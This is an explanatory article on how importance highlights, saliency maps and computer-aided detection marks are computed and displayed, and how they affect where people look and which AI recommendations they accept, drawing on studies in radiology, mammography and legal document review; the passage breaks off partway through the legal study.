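# Highlighting What an AI Model Weighted Most: Effects on Attention and Reliance

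## How a highlight shows what a model weighted, and how its effects are measured

Many AI tools mark the parts of an input that counted most towards their output. These marks are called importance highlights. A text classifier may colour certain words in a complaint, and an image classifier may colour one corner of an X-ray. When the colours on an image show the score of each area, the highlight is called a heat map or, in computer science, a saliency map. Developers add highlights to help a person judge the AI's recommendation, which is the answer that it proposes and that the person may accept or override. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues for this use with the example of a doctor whose model proposes flu. The display marks sneezing and headache as reasons for flu and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it, and the doctor can weigh those reasons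 against what she knows of the disease. Experiments test whether people use highlights in this way by recording where they look and which recommendations they accept.

In a less reassuring example, the same paper shows a message from an online discussion group and the label a classifier gave it, either "Christianity" or "Atheism". The most influential words are green if they count towards Christianity and magenta if they count towards Atheism. These words include "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives a version of the example with numbers. The classifier puts the probability of atheism at 0.58, and "Posting" has a score of 0.15, so without that word the probability would fall to 0.43.

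### From the model to a score

The 0.15 is an importance score, which measures how much a word or region contributes to the model's output. It comes from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME needs no access to the inside of a model. It makes many copies of a text, deletes a random selection of words from each and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. These amounts are the importance scores. LIME chooses them to minimise the squared differences between the formula's results and the model's outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It also limits the number of words in the formula to keep it readable. Because the 0.15 is an estimate fitted across many altered copies, deleting "Posting" from the real message might lower the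 probability by more or less than that. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides credit for a model's output among the words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) traces the idea to the Shapley value in game theory, where a player's fair share of a payoff is the average of what that player adds across every order in which players could join. In an invented example, a model estimates the probability that the two-word review "not good" is positive. Its output is 0.5 with no words, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.9 with "good" alone and 0.1 with both. If "good" joins first, it adds 0.4; if it joins after "not", it subtracts 0.3. Its score is the average, +0.05. For "not", the two effects are −0.1 and −0.8, which average −0.45. The two scores sum to −0.40, which is the change from the starting output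 of 0.5 to the final output of 0.1. Exact SHAP scores always add up in this way.

Plain deletion instead gives "good" a score of −0.3, because removing the word raises the output for the review from 0.1 to 0.4. For the same model and review, a tool built on SHAP would colour "good" as weak evidence for a positive review, while a tool built on deletion would colour it as clear evidence against one. SHAP software usually has to approximate the average for longer texts, because the number of word combinations doubles with each extra word.

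Gradient methods require access to the model's internals. They calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method for images, produces a low-resolution map (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023, *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*). For a photo of a dog, the map is more likely to show a soft blob over the head than an outline of the ears.

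Some text tools instead base highlights on the network's attention weights, internal numbers that govern how much each word feeds into the processing of the others. These weights are unrelated to human visual attention. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reported that several studies of the time had questioned whether attention weights show what a model used. They also noted that importance highlights in general assume that each part of an input contributes independently. The phrase "not good" violates this assumption because the effect of "good" depends on the word before it, which one colour per word cannot show.

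### From a score to a colour

LIME and SHAP compute scores, then pass them with their labels to ordinary plotting software, which draws the picture. The picture can be wrong even when the scores are right. Zia and Malik displayed scores from hate-speech classifiers for Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. The scores stayed correct, but with the default settings the words appeared in reverse or, in the Arabic-based scripts, as disconnected letters. A text-recognition program that read the displayed words had character error rates of 0.82 to 0.98.

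Designers have more choice in how to show scores with colour than with lettering. Suppose a tool gives one word a score of 0.64 and another a score of 0.04. If the opacity of the colour equals the score, the words have opacities of 64 and 4 percent, a ratio of 16 to 1. If the designer uses the square root of the score, the opacities are 80 and 20 percent, a ratio of 4 to 1. In the first case, one word appears decisive and a reader may not notice the tint on the other. Using the square root makes the second word look like a supporting reason, even though the scores are the same.

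Software libraries differ in how they convert scores to colour. ELI5, a Python library for displaying explanations, divides each score by the largest one and raises the result to the power 0.7 before setting the colour's lightness, so two words whose scores differ by 16 to 1 would differ by about 7 to 1 in depth of tint. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, darkens a word's background in proportion to its score, by up to 50 points on a 100-point scale for positive scores and up to 40 for negative ones. This keeps the 16 to 1 ratio between positive words, but a word at −0.64 gets a paler tint than a word at +0.64.

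Because ELI5 divides by the largest score, shrinking both scores tenfold, to 0.064 and 0.004, leaves its colours unchanged, while Captum leaves the text almost white. A reader of ELI5's display therefore cannot tell a text with one decisive word from a text in which no word mattered much. The tools also use red differently. SHAP's text display uses red for words that raise the model's output and blue for words that lower it, whereas ELI5 and Captum use red for words that lower it.

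The designer of a heat map must also decide how to treat extreme and negative values. By default, Captum caps the few highest scores so that a handful of pixels does not leave the rest of the map pale. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* documentation describes a setting that clips every negative value, which hides the evidence against the model's answer. In a 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues, participants judged whether a Grad-CAM map of an image-recognition model matched an object in a photograph. The map was shown as a plain mask, contour lines or a continuous heat map, and the form changed their judgements. Participants were also more forgiving of maps that spilled over the edge of the object than of maps that covered only part of it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that readers misjudge colour strength, so even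 a good colour rule does not ensure that they interpret a highlight correctly.

### What a mark can mean

Highlights that look alike can carry different information. On a chest X-ray, a warm area in a heat map is a place that pushed the classifier towards "pneumonia". It may contain the disease or a label that the hospital printed on the film. A box around a spot on the lung is a detection mark, which shows where a system detected a possible target, though the system may also have used the surrounding tissue outside the box. When a language model answers a question about a contract, a highlighted clause is usually evidence that a reader could use to confirm the answer, whether or not the model used that clause to produce it.

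Each kind of highlight therefore needs a different check. One can test whether a model used a region by changing the region and running the model again. A radiologist tests a detection mark by looking inside the box, and a lawyer tests an evidence highlight by reading the clause and asking whether the answer follows from it. Software rarely shows users which check applies, and Schuff and colleagues argue that readers instead guess who marked the text and why. People mark text to summarise it, memorise it or flag something surprising, and a reader may suppose that the machine had one of these aims.

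A heat map also shows where the region a model weighted is, but not how the model used it. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of heat maps from image classifiers, treats this as a central limitation. For example, if two dog breeds differ in the shape of the muzzle, a heat map over the muzzle would look much the same whichever breed the model chose.

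### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight is faithful to the extent that it marks what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it marks what a person finds sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, because a highlight can have either without the other.

The newsgroup classifier is an example where the highlight is faithful but implausible. The classifier was right on 94 percent of messages it had not seen in training, yet "Posting" was among the words it depended on. Ribeiro and colleagues traced this to the training data, where the word appeared in 22 percent of the messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the Atheism class. The highlight on "Posting" is an accurate sign of a bad classifier that would fail on messages from anywhere else, even though the highlight looks like a display error.

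Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights would have no connection with the words the model used. Better decisions therefore cannot establish that highlights are faithful to what the model used, and asking people whether a highlight looks right measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg were most worried about a judge who consults a model's prediction of reoffending and mistakes a sensible-looking highlight for the model's actual reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as the power to convince people regardless of whether the model is right, and treats pursuing it in AI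 explanations as an ethical issue.

Tests of faithfulness do not rely on human opinion. In an erasure test, a researcher deletes the words with the highest scores and checks that the output changes, then deletes the words with the lowest scores and checks that it does not. Related tests exist for heat maps. No highlight passes perfectly, because each one simplifies the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary between models, tasks and single inputs. Some behaviour cannot be shown by highlighting. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no single patch explains the label. A good result on an automated test also does not predict that a highlight will help people. Müller found that such results typically differ from those of studies in which people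 work with the heat maps.

### Where people look

A highlight can affect people before they form any view of what it means. The eye tends to go to whatever differs sharply from its surroundings in colour or brightness, a property called visual salience. A single orange word on a page of black text is more salient than any one of ten orange words, because the ten compete with each other. Viewers' goals also affect where they look. Someone looking for a date will scan for digits and can miss an orange adjective, while someone who has learned that coloured words are usually relevant will seek them out. Salience depends on the display rather than on the model's importance scores, so the word the model weighted most can be inconspicuous if its tint is pale.

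What people talk about provides indirect evidence of this pull on attention. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a user study in which participants named the features they thought mattered to an image classifier. Those who saw heat maps mentioned legs, outlines, tails and bellies much more often, while the others spoke more of background and colour. The pull becomes a problem when a heat map leaves important features unmarked. Müller cites a study of chess players in which people were liable to miss such features.

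Eye tracking measures visual attention directly. A camera follows the eyes, software estimates many times a second where on the screen they are pointed, and the researcher adds up the time spent on each region, called its dwell time. Coverage is the share of the document or image that the gaze passes over at all. If highlighted words take up 10 percent of a text and a reader spends 6 of 20 seconds on them, they receive 30 percent of the dwell time, three times their share of the text. The colour may not be the cause, because readers might linger on the words a model weights heavily even without it, so the researcher needs a second group who read the same words without colour. Long dwell time is also ambiguous, because people look longer both at what interests them and at what confuses them.

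Scroll logs are cheaper but less precise. The browser records which part of a document was in the window and for how long, so hundreds of people can take part from home. Researchers can tell from a log that a reader never reached the last page, but not whether she read a paragraph that was in the window for thirty seconds.

### Which recommendations people accept

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or overriding a system's recommendations. Overreliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance is overriding correct ones. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that one cannot be used to measure the other, because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly without ever having checked its advice.

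Let Ac be the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts, Aw the share of wrong ones that the person accepts, and p the AI's accuracy. Discrimination, the ability to tell good recommendations from bad, is then

*Discrimination = Ac − Aw*

In a yes-or-no task a person ends up right by accepting a correct recommendation or by overriding a wrong one, so

*Final accuracy = p × Ac + (1 − p) × (1 − Aw)*

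The table applies these formulas to two invented groups. Both see the same recommendations, and one also sees highlights.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (Ac) | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (Aw) | 40% | 70% |
| Discrimination (Ac − Aw) | 40 points | 25 points |
| Agreement with the AI, if it is right 80% of the time | 72% | 90% |
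| Final accuracy, if the AI is right 80% of the time | 76% | 82% |
| Final accuracy, if the AI is right 50% of the time | 70% | 62.5% |

With the better AI, agreement and accuracy both rise, even though the second group is worse at telling good recommendations from bad. The group accepts nearly every recommendation, and its accuracy rises because most of them are right. A report of only agreement and accuracy would therefore make the highlight look like a success. A person who accepted every recommendation unread would score 80 percent, with a discrimination of zero. With the weaker AI, the same behaviour lowers accuracy by 7.5 points. For these numbers, the highlight improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than two times in three.

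High discrimination does not guarantee high accuracy either. Someone who accepts 60 percent of correct recommendations and 10 percent of wrong ones has a discrimination of 50 points, better than either group. But with the 80 percent AI she is only 66 percent accurate, because she rejects so many correct recommendations. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two problems by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always in the most favourable cases. The person's shortfall against that ideal is a failure to discriminate, and the rest of the loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. They use "over-reliance" to mean following the AI too often overall, not accepting a particular wrong answer.

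An answer counted as acceptance may also match the AI's recommendation by coincidence. Suppose a person never looks at the recommendations and answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, whether the AI is right or wrong. Her answers match 80 percent of the correct recommendations and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so her discrimination is 60 points even though she didn't use the AI. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only over the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. To know the person's own answer, an experimenter has to ask for it before showing the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments did this and then let participants change their minds. Researchers can then count how often people correct their own mistakes after good advice and how often they keep a right answer despite bad advice. However, a highlight may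 draw the eye less under this procedure, because participants have already gone through the material once before it appears.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the measure. Several of the studies in Müller's review found that heat maps raised agreement with the AI without raising accuracy. Where people had to classify images themselves, the reported gains in accuracy came largely from studies that compared heat maps with random guessing. In one, researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "class 1", so only the heat maps distinguished the four options. Participants beat chance, but this is weak evidence that a heat map adds anything when people can read the name of the class the AI recommends.

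## Boxes and marks on medical images

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software uses boxes and symbols to mark possible disease on medical images. These marks show what the software detected rather than what it weighted most, but they provide the most direct evidence of how a mark redirects the eye. When researchers know where a lesion is, they can time how soon a reader's gaze reaches it and compare boxed with unboxed lesions.

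A box is also a recommendation in itself. A box on a lung means that a lesion may be there, and the absence of a box implies that there is no lesion. A radiologist accepts the recommendation by reporting a lesion inside the box, or by reporting none when no box appears. A heat map that accompanies a diagnosis instead leaves the reader to work out how the coloured area supports it.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

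Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded the eye movements of three radiologists, with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, as they read 180 chest X-rays. A single nodule or mass was present in 120 of the X-rays, and the other 60 had none. Each radiologist read every image with boxes visible from the start, then read them all again without boxes at least two weeks later.

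The researchers took the correct boxes from the annotations supplied with the images, and a radiologist placed the false ones on structures that people often mistake for lesions, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows. No AI produced any of them, but the researchers told the readers that the boxes came from an AI with 80 percent sensitivity (the share of lesions it detects) and 80 percent specificity (the share of healthy images it leaves unmarked). The display matched those figures, with correct boxes on 96 of the 120 lesions and no box on 48 of the 60 healthy images.

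The main gaze analysis covers only the 96 lesions with correct boxes. Matsumoto and colleagues describe the pattern they found as "find fast, verify thoroughly". With the boxes on, readers looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. Reading time rose by 4.9 seconds, and readers spent most of the extra time on other parts of the image. Their gaze followed a longer path, and coverage of the lung field rose by 10.5 percentage points.

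All three radiologists found more of the correctly boxed lesions with the display on, but their results on the other images varied. The table shows how many images each radiologist read correctly with the boxes, followed by the number without them. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages, and those for lesions with a false box elsewhere come from subtracting the other groups from each radiologist's total.

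| Images (correct with boxes / without) | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 lesions with a correct box | 80 / 67 | 95 / 79 | 82 / 61 |
| 12 unmarked lesions, no box elsewhere | 8 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 7 / 5 |
| 12 unmarked lesions, false box elsewhere | 9 / 7 | 0 / 8 | 6 / 6 |
| 12 healthy images with a false box | 11 / 12 | 2 / 7 | 10 / 12 |
| 48 healthy images without a box | 35 / 45 | 47 / 31 | 42 / 46 |
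| All 180 images | 143 / 138 | 146 / 133 | 147 / 130 |

Radiologist 2 followed the boxes most often, giving the answer they implied 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 and 77.4 percent for the other two radiologists. Of the 12 unmarked lesions with no false box elsewhere, Radiologist 2 got 2 right with the display on and 8 with it off. Of the 12 with a false box elsewhere, Radiologist 2 found none with the display on and 8 with it off. The other two radiologists did slightly better on unmarked lesions with the display on than with it off.

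Radiologist 2's total score was still higher with the boxes (146) than without them (133), because most of the boxes were correct. A person who copied the display without looking at the X-rays would have scored 144. Radiologist 2 had become about as accurate as the boxes and had adopted most of their mistakes.

Excluding the lesions with a false box elsewhere, Radiologist 2 accepted 99 percent of correct displays and 71 percent of wrong ones, a discrimination of 28 points. Radiologists 1 and 3 had much higher discriminations, of 59 and 61 points. These figures include answers that matched the display by coincidence. Radiologist 1, for instance, was right on 115 of the 144 correctly displayed images with the boxes and on 112 without them, so this reader's high discrimination probably comes more from their own reading of the X-rays than from skilful use of the boxes.

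Quick reading alone cannot explain why Radiologist 2 missed more of the unmarked lesions when the boxes were shown. On the correctly boxed images, this reader took a median of 5.2 seconds and covered 53 percent of the lung field, while the others took 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74 to 86 percent. But Radiologist 2 searched even less without the boxes, covering 47 percent in 4.4 seconds, and still found two-thirds of the lesions that the boxes had left unmarked. With the boxes, Radiologist 2 may have looked at those lesions and deferred to the empty display, or may have stopped searching sooner when no box appeared. The main gaze analysis cannot separate these possibilities because it excludes every image on which the display was wrong.

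A more general weakness is that every radiologist saw the boxes in the first session, so any habit of reading more slowly or cautiously in a first session would look like an effect of the boxes. The 48 healthy images without a box offer a partial check, because they looked identical both times. Radiologist 1 wrongly reported a lesion on 13 of them in the first session and 3 in the second, and Radiologist 3 did so on 6 and then 2. They may have been more suspicious during the first session, or they may have searched harder because they knew that the AI missed a fifth of lesions. Either tendency would also have helped them find lesions inside boxes.

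The evidence on missed lesions is weak because one image in a group of 12 changes the result by more than 8 percentage points, and the large loss occurred in one reader. Matsumoto and colleagues call the work a pilot and caution against firm conclusions about differences between readers. The experiment is better evidence that a box changes where radiologists look than of how often radiologists in general miss lesions that a box omits.

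### Marks on mammograms

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (*Radiology*, 2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested a commercial AI with 12 Dutch breast-screening radiologists. The paper is also a chapter of Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026). The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read them first unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara 2.1.0, which scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

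When a radiologist opened a case, Transpara showed a risk category ranging from low to very high. It showed marks and region scores only after the radiologist clicked a button, so the radiologist could search the images before seeing which areas the AI had flagged as possible cancer.

The radiologists separated cancers from healthy cases better with the AI. Their area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their decisions about whether to call a woman back for tests changed less. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99 on these cases, so the radiologists did not make full use of its advice.

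With the AI, the radiologists looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. The share of the breast their gaze covered fell from 11.1 to 9.5 percent, with a drop for 10 of the 12 radiologists. Their eyes did not reach the lesion any sooner, which makes sense because the marks were still hidden when the search began. Average reading time barely changed, but they spent 5 seconds less on cases the AI rated low risk and more than 10 seconds longer on those it rated medium-high.

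Gommers also used gaze to classify the missed cancers. A miss was a search error if the radiologist never looked at the lesion, a recognition error if they looked at it for a second or less, and a decision error if they looked at it for longer. Across 900 readings of cancer cases, misses fell from 165 to 115. The reported percentages imply that search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from 50 to 24 and decision errors from 94 to 81. The shares of the three kinds did not change significantly, so the breakdown is only suggestive. However, in most of the remaining misses the radiologist had looked at the cancer for more than a second and still decided against a recall, so drawing the eye to the right place would not have prevented them.

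The AI helped most when its rating was clearly right. On healthy cases that it rated low risk, false recalls fell from 35 to 10 in 564 readings. On the four cancers that it rated only intermediate, correct recalls fell from 22 to 19 in 48 readings. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled one of these cancers, which was invasive, when reading alone, but only four did with the AI. The AI also rated one healthy woman medium-high, and the number of radiologists who recalled her rose from six to ten. These cases are too few for a statistical test, but they show radiologists moving towards misleading ratings, both too low and too high.

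None of the cancers received a low-risk rating, so the experiment could not show whether a radiologist who looks at less of the breast will miss a cancer that this AI rates low-risk. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study of such errors, in which Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham gave mammogram readers AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity dropped by 32 percentage points and their fixation rates fell.

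### Why coverage moved in opposite directions

The order of the sessions could by itself explain why the two experiments had conflicting results on coverage. Matsumoto and colleagues showed the marks in the first session, and Gommers showed them in the second. In both experiments, coverage was higher in the first session. If people search an image less widely the second time they see it, the marks would appear to widen the search in Matsumoto's experiment and narrow it in Gommers's, even if the marks had no effect.

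Gommers thinks memory is unlikely to have driven her results. The radiologists waited at least seven weeks and received no feedback, and earlier research had found no significant effect of memory on reading performance. These arguments are reasonable for accuracy but less convincing for coverage, because a person can search a familiar kind of image more efficiently without remembering the diagnosis.

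The finding of longer dwell time on lesions is better supported. Dwell time was longer with the marks in both experiments, even though the marks came in the first session of one and the second session of the other. A simple order effect would have made dwell time longer with the marks in one experiment and shorter in the other.

The experiments also averaged coverage over different kinds of image. The chest X-ray average includes only images with a correctly boxed lesion. The mammography average includes all 150 cases, 47 of which were healthy and rated low risk by the AI. Radiologists read these low-risk cases faster with the AI, and spending less time on them would reduce average coverage. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect a difference in how radiologists view images that contain something to verify and images that the AI has suggested are clear.

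The timing of the marks may also matter. A radiologist who sees a box immediately can inspect it and then search the rest of the lungs. The mammography readers did most of their searching before they clicked to see the marks, with coverage of 7.5 percent before the click and 4.7 percent after it. They had less reason to start a new search of the whole breast once the marks appeared.

Expectations could have had a similar effect. The chest X-ray readers knew that the AI's stated sensitivity was only 80 percent, which gave them a reason to keep looking after checking a box. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites earlier work in which people searched more exhaustively after hearing that a detection system was less accurate.

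Finally, the two experiments measured coverage differently. Gommers drew a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle around each point where the eye paused, then measured how much of the breast the circles covered. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into a grid and counted every cell the gaze path crossed, with a margin on each side. Under their method, a reader who glances back and forth between a box and the other lung gains coverage without pausing in between. This helps explain why coverage was 47 to 86 percent in the lung experiment and around 10 percent in the mammography experiment, although the mammography readers also had four large images to view instead of one.

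An experiment that randomised the order of the sessions and varied when the marks appeared could separate most of these explanations. Until then, we can fairly conclude that marks make people look at a marked lesion for longer, but not that they generally widen or narrow the rest of the search.

### Missing and misplaced marks in the laboratory

Gommers reports that Dutch screening found cancer in only 0.72 percent of participants in 2024, whereas half of the cases in her experiment and two-thirds of the chest X-rays contained a lesion. Testing radiologists at realistic rates would take thousands of images, and their time is scarce. Psychologists therefore often train lay people to look for a simple target that rarely appears.

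People become worse at finding things that seldom appear. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. They also demand more evidence before they report a target.

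Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, used eye tracking to compare lay people searching with and without marks. Those with marks searched a smaller area and relied on the marks enough to miss unmarked targets. This agrees with the fall in coverage among the mammography radiologists, but it is stronger evidence on unmarked targets because the researchers controlled which targets the marks omitted.

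In 2020, Drew and other colleagues studied the problem again by having people search for a letter T among Ls. Wrong marks did more damage when only 10 percent of the displays contained a T than when Ts were common. The damage was smaller when participants had to click on a location to learn whether the system had flagged it. Kunar points out that that research compared each kind of mark with no marks but never compared the two kinds with each other. It also awarded points for good results, which may have encouraged participants to ask for marks more often.

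Marks on medical images are hard to ignore, even when people try. Patterson and Kunar describe earlier experiments in which researchers told people to ignore the marks on a mammogram. People still did better when a mark was on the cancer and worse when it was in the wrong place. Brightly coloured boxes stand out so strongly from grey tissue that people may glance at them before they can follow the instruction.

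### Showing marks after an unaided search

A designer can instead hide the marks until the person has finished looking. Kunar compared three ways of doing this in two experiments, each with 20 University of Warwick students who had no training in reading mammograms. Kunar placed images of cancerous masses on healthy mammograms and used a red box as the mark. No AI was involved. In each condition the students judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. The box enclosed the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent in 20. It also appeared on a quarter of the 900 healthy images.

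In the first experiment, the box either appeared with the image or was available on request after the participant had answered. When it was optional, the students asked to see it on only 34 percent of images. They missed 32 percent of cancers with the optional box and 26 percent with the automatic one, but their false alarm rate was much lower with the optional box, at 17 percent compared with 30 percent. This is probably because they never saw the false box on most of the healthy images that had one, rather than because they judged the images better. When they did ask for the box on those images, their false alarms rose again. Many participants also answered carelessly fast. Kunar excluded one of them and discarded 14.3 percent of the remaining data because the answers were too quick or too slow.

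The second experiment made the later box compulsory. Participants searched the mammogram, gave an answer, saw the image again with its box, if it had one, and then confirmed or changed their answer. They missed 21 percent of cancers this way, compared with 29 percent when the box appeared from the start. False alarms did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

The improvement came from cancers for which the box was in the wrong place. When there was no box, misses did not differ significantly between the conditions. When the box enclosed the cancer, the delay raised misses from 6 to 11 percent.

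Attention may explain why delaying the box helped. A box that appears with the mammogram draws the eye first, so the person may never look properly at a cancer on the other side of the breast. Searching unaided first gives the person a chance to find that cancer, and then an answer to defend when a misplaced box appears. This would also explain why delay made no clear difference when there was no box.

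Kunar doubts that the later box prompted participants to search again more carefully. First answers took 1,253 milliseconds on average and second answers took 519, which is too little time for a thorough second search. Kunar thinks it more likely that participants saw the box, assumed that the software had found something they had missed and changed their answer to "present".

This explanation makes the result less reassuring, because a participant could report a cancer based on a box over healthy tissue and be counted as correct when the cancer was elsewhere in the mammogram. Participants reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so the experiment cannot show how many of the extra detections were cancers they had seen and how many were lucky answers. Participants became more willing to report a cancer under the delayed procedure, and an overall measure of their ability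 to tell cancers from healthy images did not improve. But greater willingness should also have produced more false alarms, and it did not. Kunar calls these results puzzling and recommends that researchers ask people to click on the cancer in future experiments.

People do worse on correctly boxed cancers when the box is delayed, possibly because they are attached to their first answer. Someone who has just decided that a mammogram is clear can treat the box as another false alarm. A late box may also be easier to ignore because the person is already familiar with the image.

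Whether delay reduces misses overall therefore depends on how accurate the marks are. In this experiment, the software correctly marked 60 of every 100 cancers. Delay raised the miss rate among those 60 from 6 to 11 percent, which means three more missed cancers, so it had to prevent more than three misses among the other 40 to reduce the total. If a system correctly marked 95 of every 100 cancers and people behaved the same way, delay would cause almost five extra misses among those 95 and could prevent misses only among the other five. An accurate system could therefore be safer with immediate marks, at least by this measure.

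Delaying the marks can also weaken the first search. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that marks would follow looked at less of the image than people who expected none. They may have relied on the marks to catch what they missed. Kunar's participants still did better with delayed marks, and she recommends delaying them by default in clinics. According to her 2022 account, the US Food and Drug Administration already required readers to view the mammogram without marks before turning them on.

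It is uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over to radiologists. Kunar chose cancers that were easy to recognise once a person looked at them, so many of the students' misses were probably search errors. When the Dutch radiologists read without the AI, only about 13 percent of their misses were search errors, while 57 percent were decision errors. Searching unaided first can help a reader find a cancer that a misplaced box would have distracted them from, but it may do little when the reader sees the cancer and judges it harmless.

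### Messages beside the image

If boxes misled people only by attracting the eye, moving the advice off the image should remove the problem. Patterson and Kunar tested this in four experiments with 152 lay participants, who looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A text message beside the image replaced the box. The messages, which were also simulated, correctly warned of 20 of the 30 cancers and gave false warnings on 90 of the 270 healthy images.

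Overall, participants missed more cancers when there was no warning than when there was one, and they raised more false alarms when a warning was wrong. The messages did not mark any location on the mammogram, so participants were responding to the claim that a cancer was present, not to a bright box drawing their eye. A box on a medical image conveys the same claim and also draws the eye, so an experiment that only compares boxes with no boxes cannot separate the two influences.

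In two of the experiments, participants saw a message only when the system suspected cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" if the system suspected nothing. Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap in miss rates between cancers with and without a warning was wider. An explicit all-clear may give people more reason to stop looking than seeing no message.

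The gap was also wider with the definite warning "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely". Even so, participants missed the fewest cancers overall when the definite warning appeared only on suspicious images, and false alarms did not differ significantly between the four versions. Contrary to the general pattern, when "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, participants missed more of the cancers with a warning than of those without one. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result.

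None of the four experiments had a group that worked without any messages. They show that people's errors followed the advice, but not how many of the cancers without a warning the same people would have found on their own.

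## Highlighted passages in legal complaints

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, found that highlights did not measurably change where law students spent their time in complaints, the documents with which plaintiffs start civil lawsuits. But they measured time with a scroll log, which cannot detect some of the shifts that highlights are most likely to cause. US complaints usually run to between 10 and 100 double-spaced pages, and highlights seem likely to change where people look in long documents, because a reader who trusts them can skip most of the pages.

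### How the tool coloured the complaints

The AI was a neural network that Thomson Reuters, a legal information company, had trained on 800,000 court cases and the summaries its editors had written for them. It summarized the allegations in each complaint in one sentence. One summary, for example, was that the defendants had breached a company's operating agreement by taking out a mortgage and admitting new members without consent.

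The highlights came from the network's attention weights, as *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) describes. For each word of the summary, the network assigns a weight to every word of the complaint. The tool averages these weights over the summary, smooths them across five neighbouring words and rescales them so that the lowest score in the document is 0 and the highest is 1. The score sets the opacity of a blue background. Nielsen and colleagues used the square root of the score, which makes weakly weighted words easier to see.

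The network processes only about the first 4,800 words of a case. The tool scores the rest 0, so unprocessed text looks the same as text that the network processed but gave almost no weight.

### Where the students spent their time

The experiment took place in early 2022 with 206 students from nine US law schools. They read three complaints, always in the same order, about race discrimination at work, a dispute within a company and debt collection. They answered questions about each complaint's contents and judged whether the plaintiff should win.

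Nielsen and colleagues compared students who had only the summary with students who had both the summary and the highlights. A companion paper, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), describes two other groups among the same 206 participants, one with only highlights and one with no AI. If the four groups were about equal in size, the comparison of reading time involved only about 100 students.

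Every second, the software recorded the top and bottom lines of the complaint visible on the student's screen. The researchers used this log to calculate how long each word had been visible, added up the times for each group and divided by the total. The resulting distribution shows what share of the group's time went to each part of the document.

They compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic, D, is the largest gap between the distributions' running totals. Suppose a complaint fills four screens, and one group spends 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of its time on them while the other spends 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent. The running totals are 40, 70, 90 and 100 percent for the first group and 30, 60, 90 and 100 percent for the second. The largest gap is 10 percentage points, so D is 0.10.

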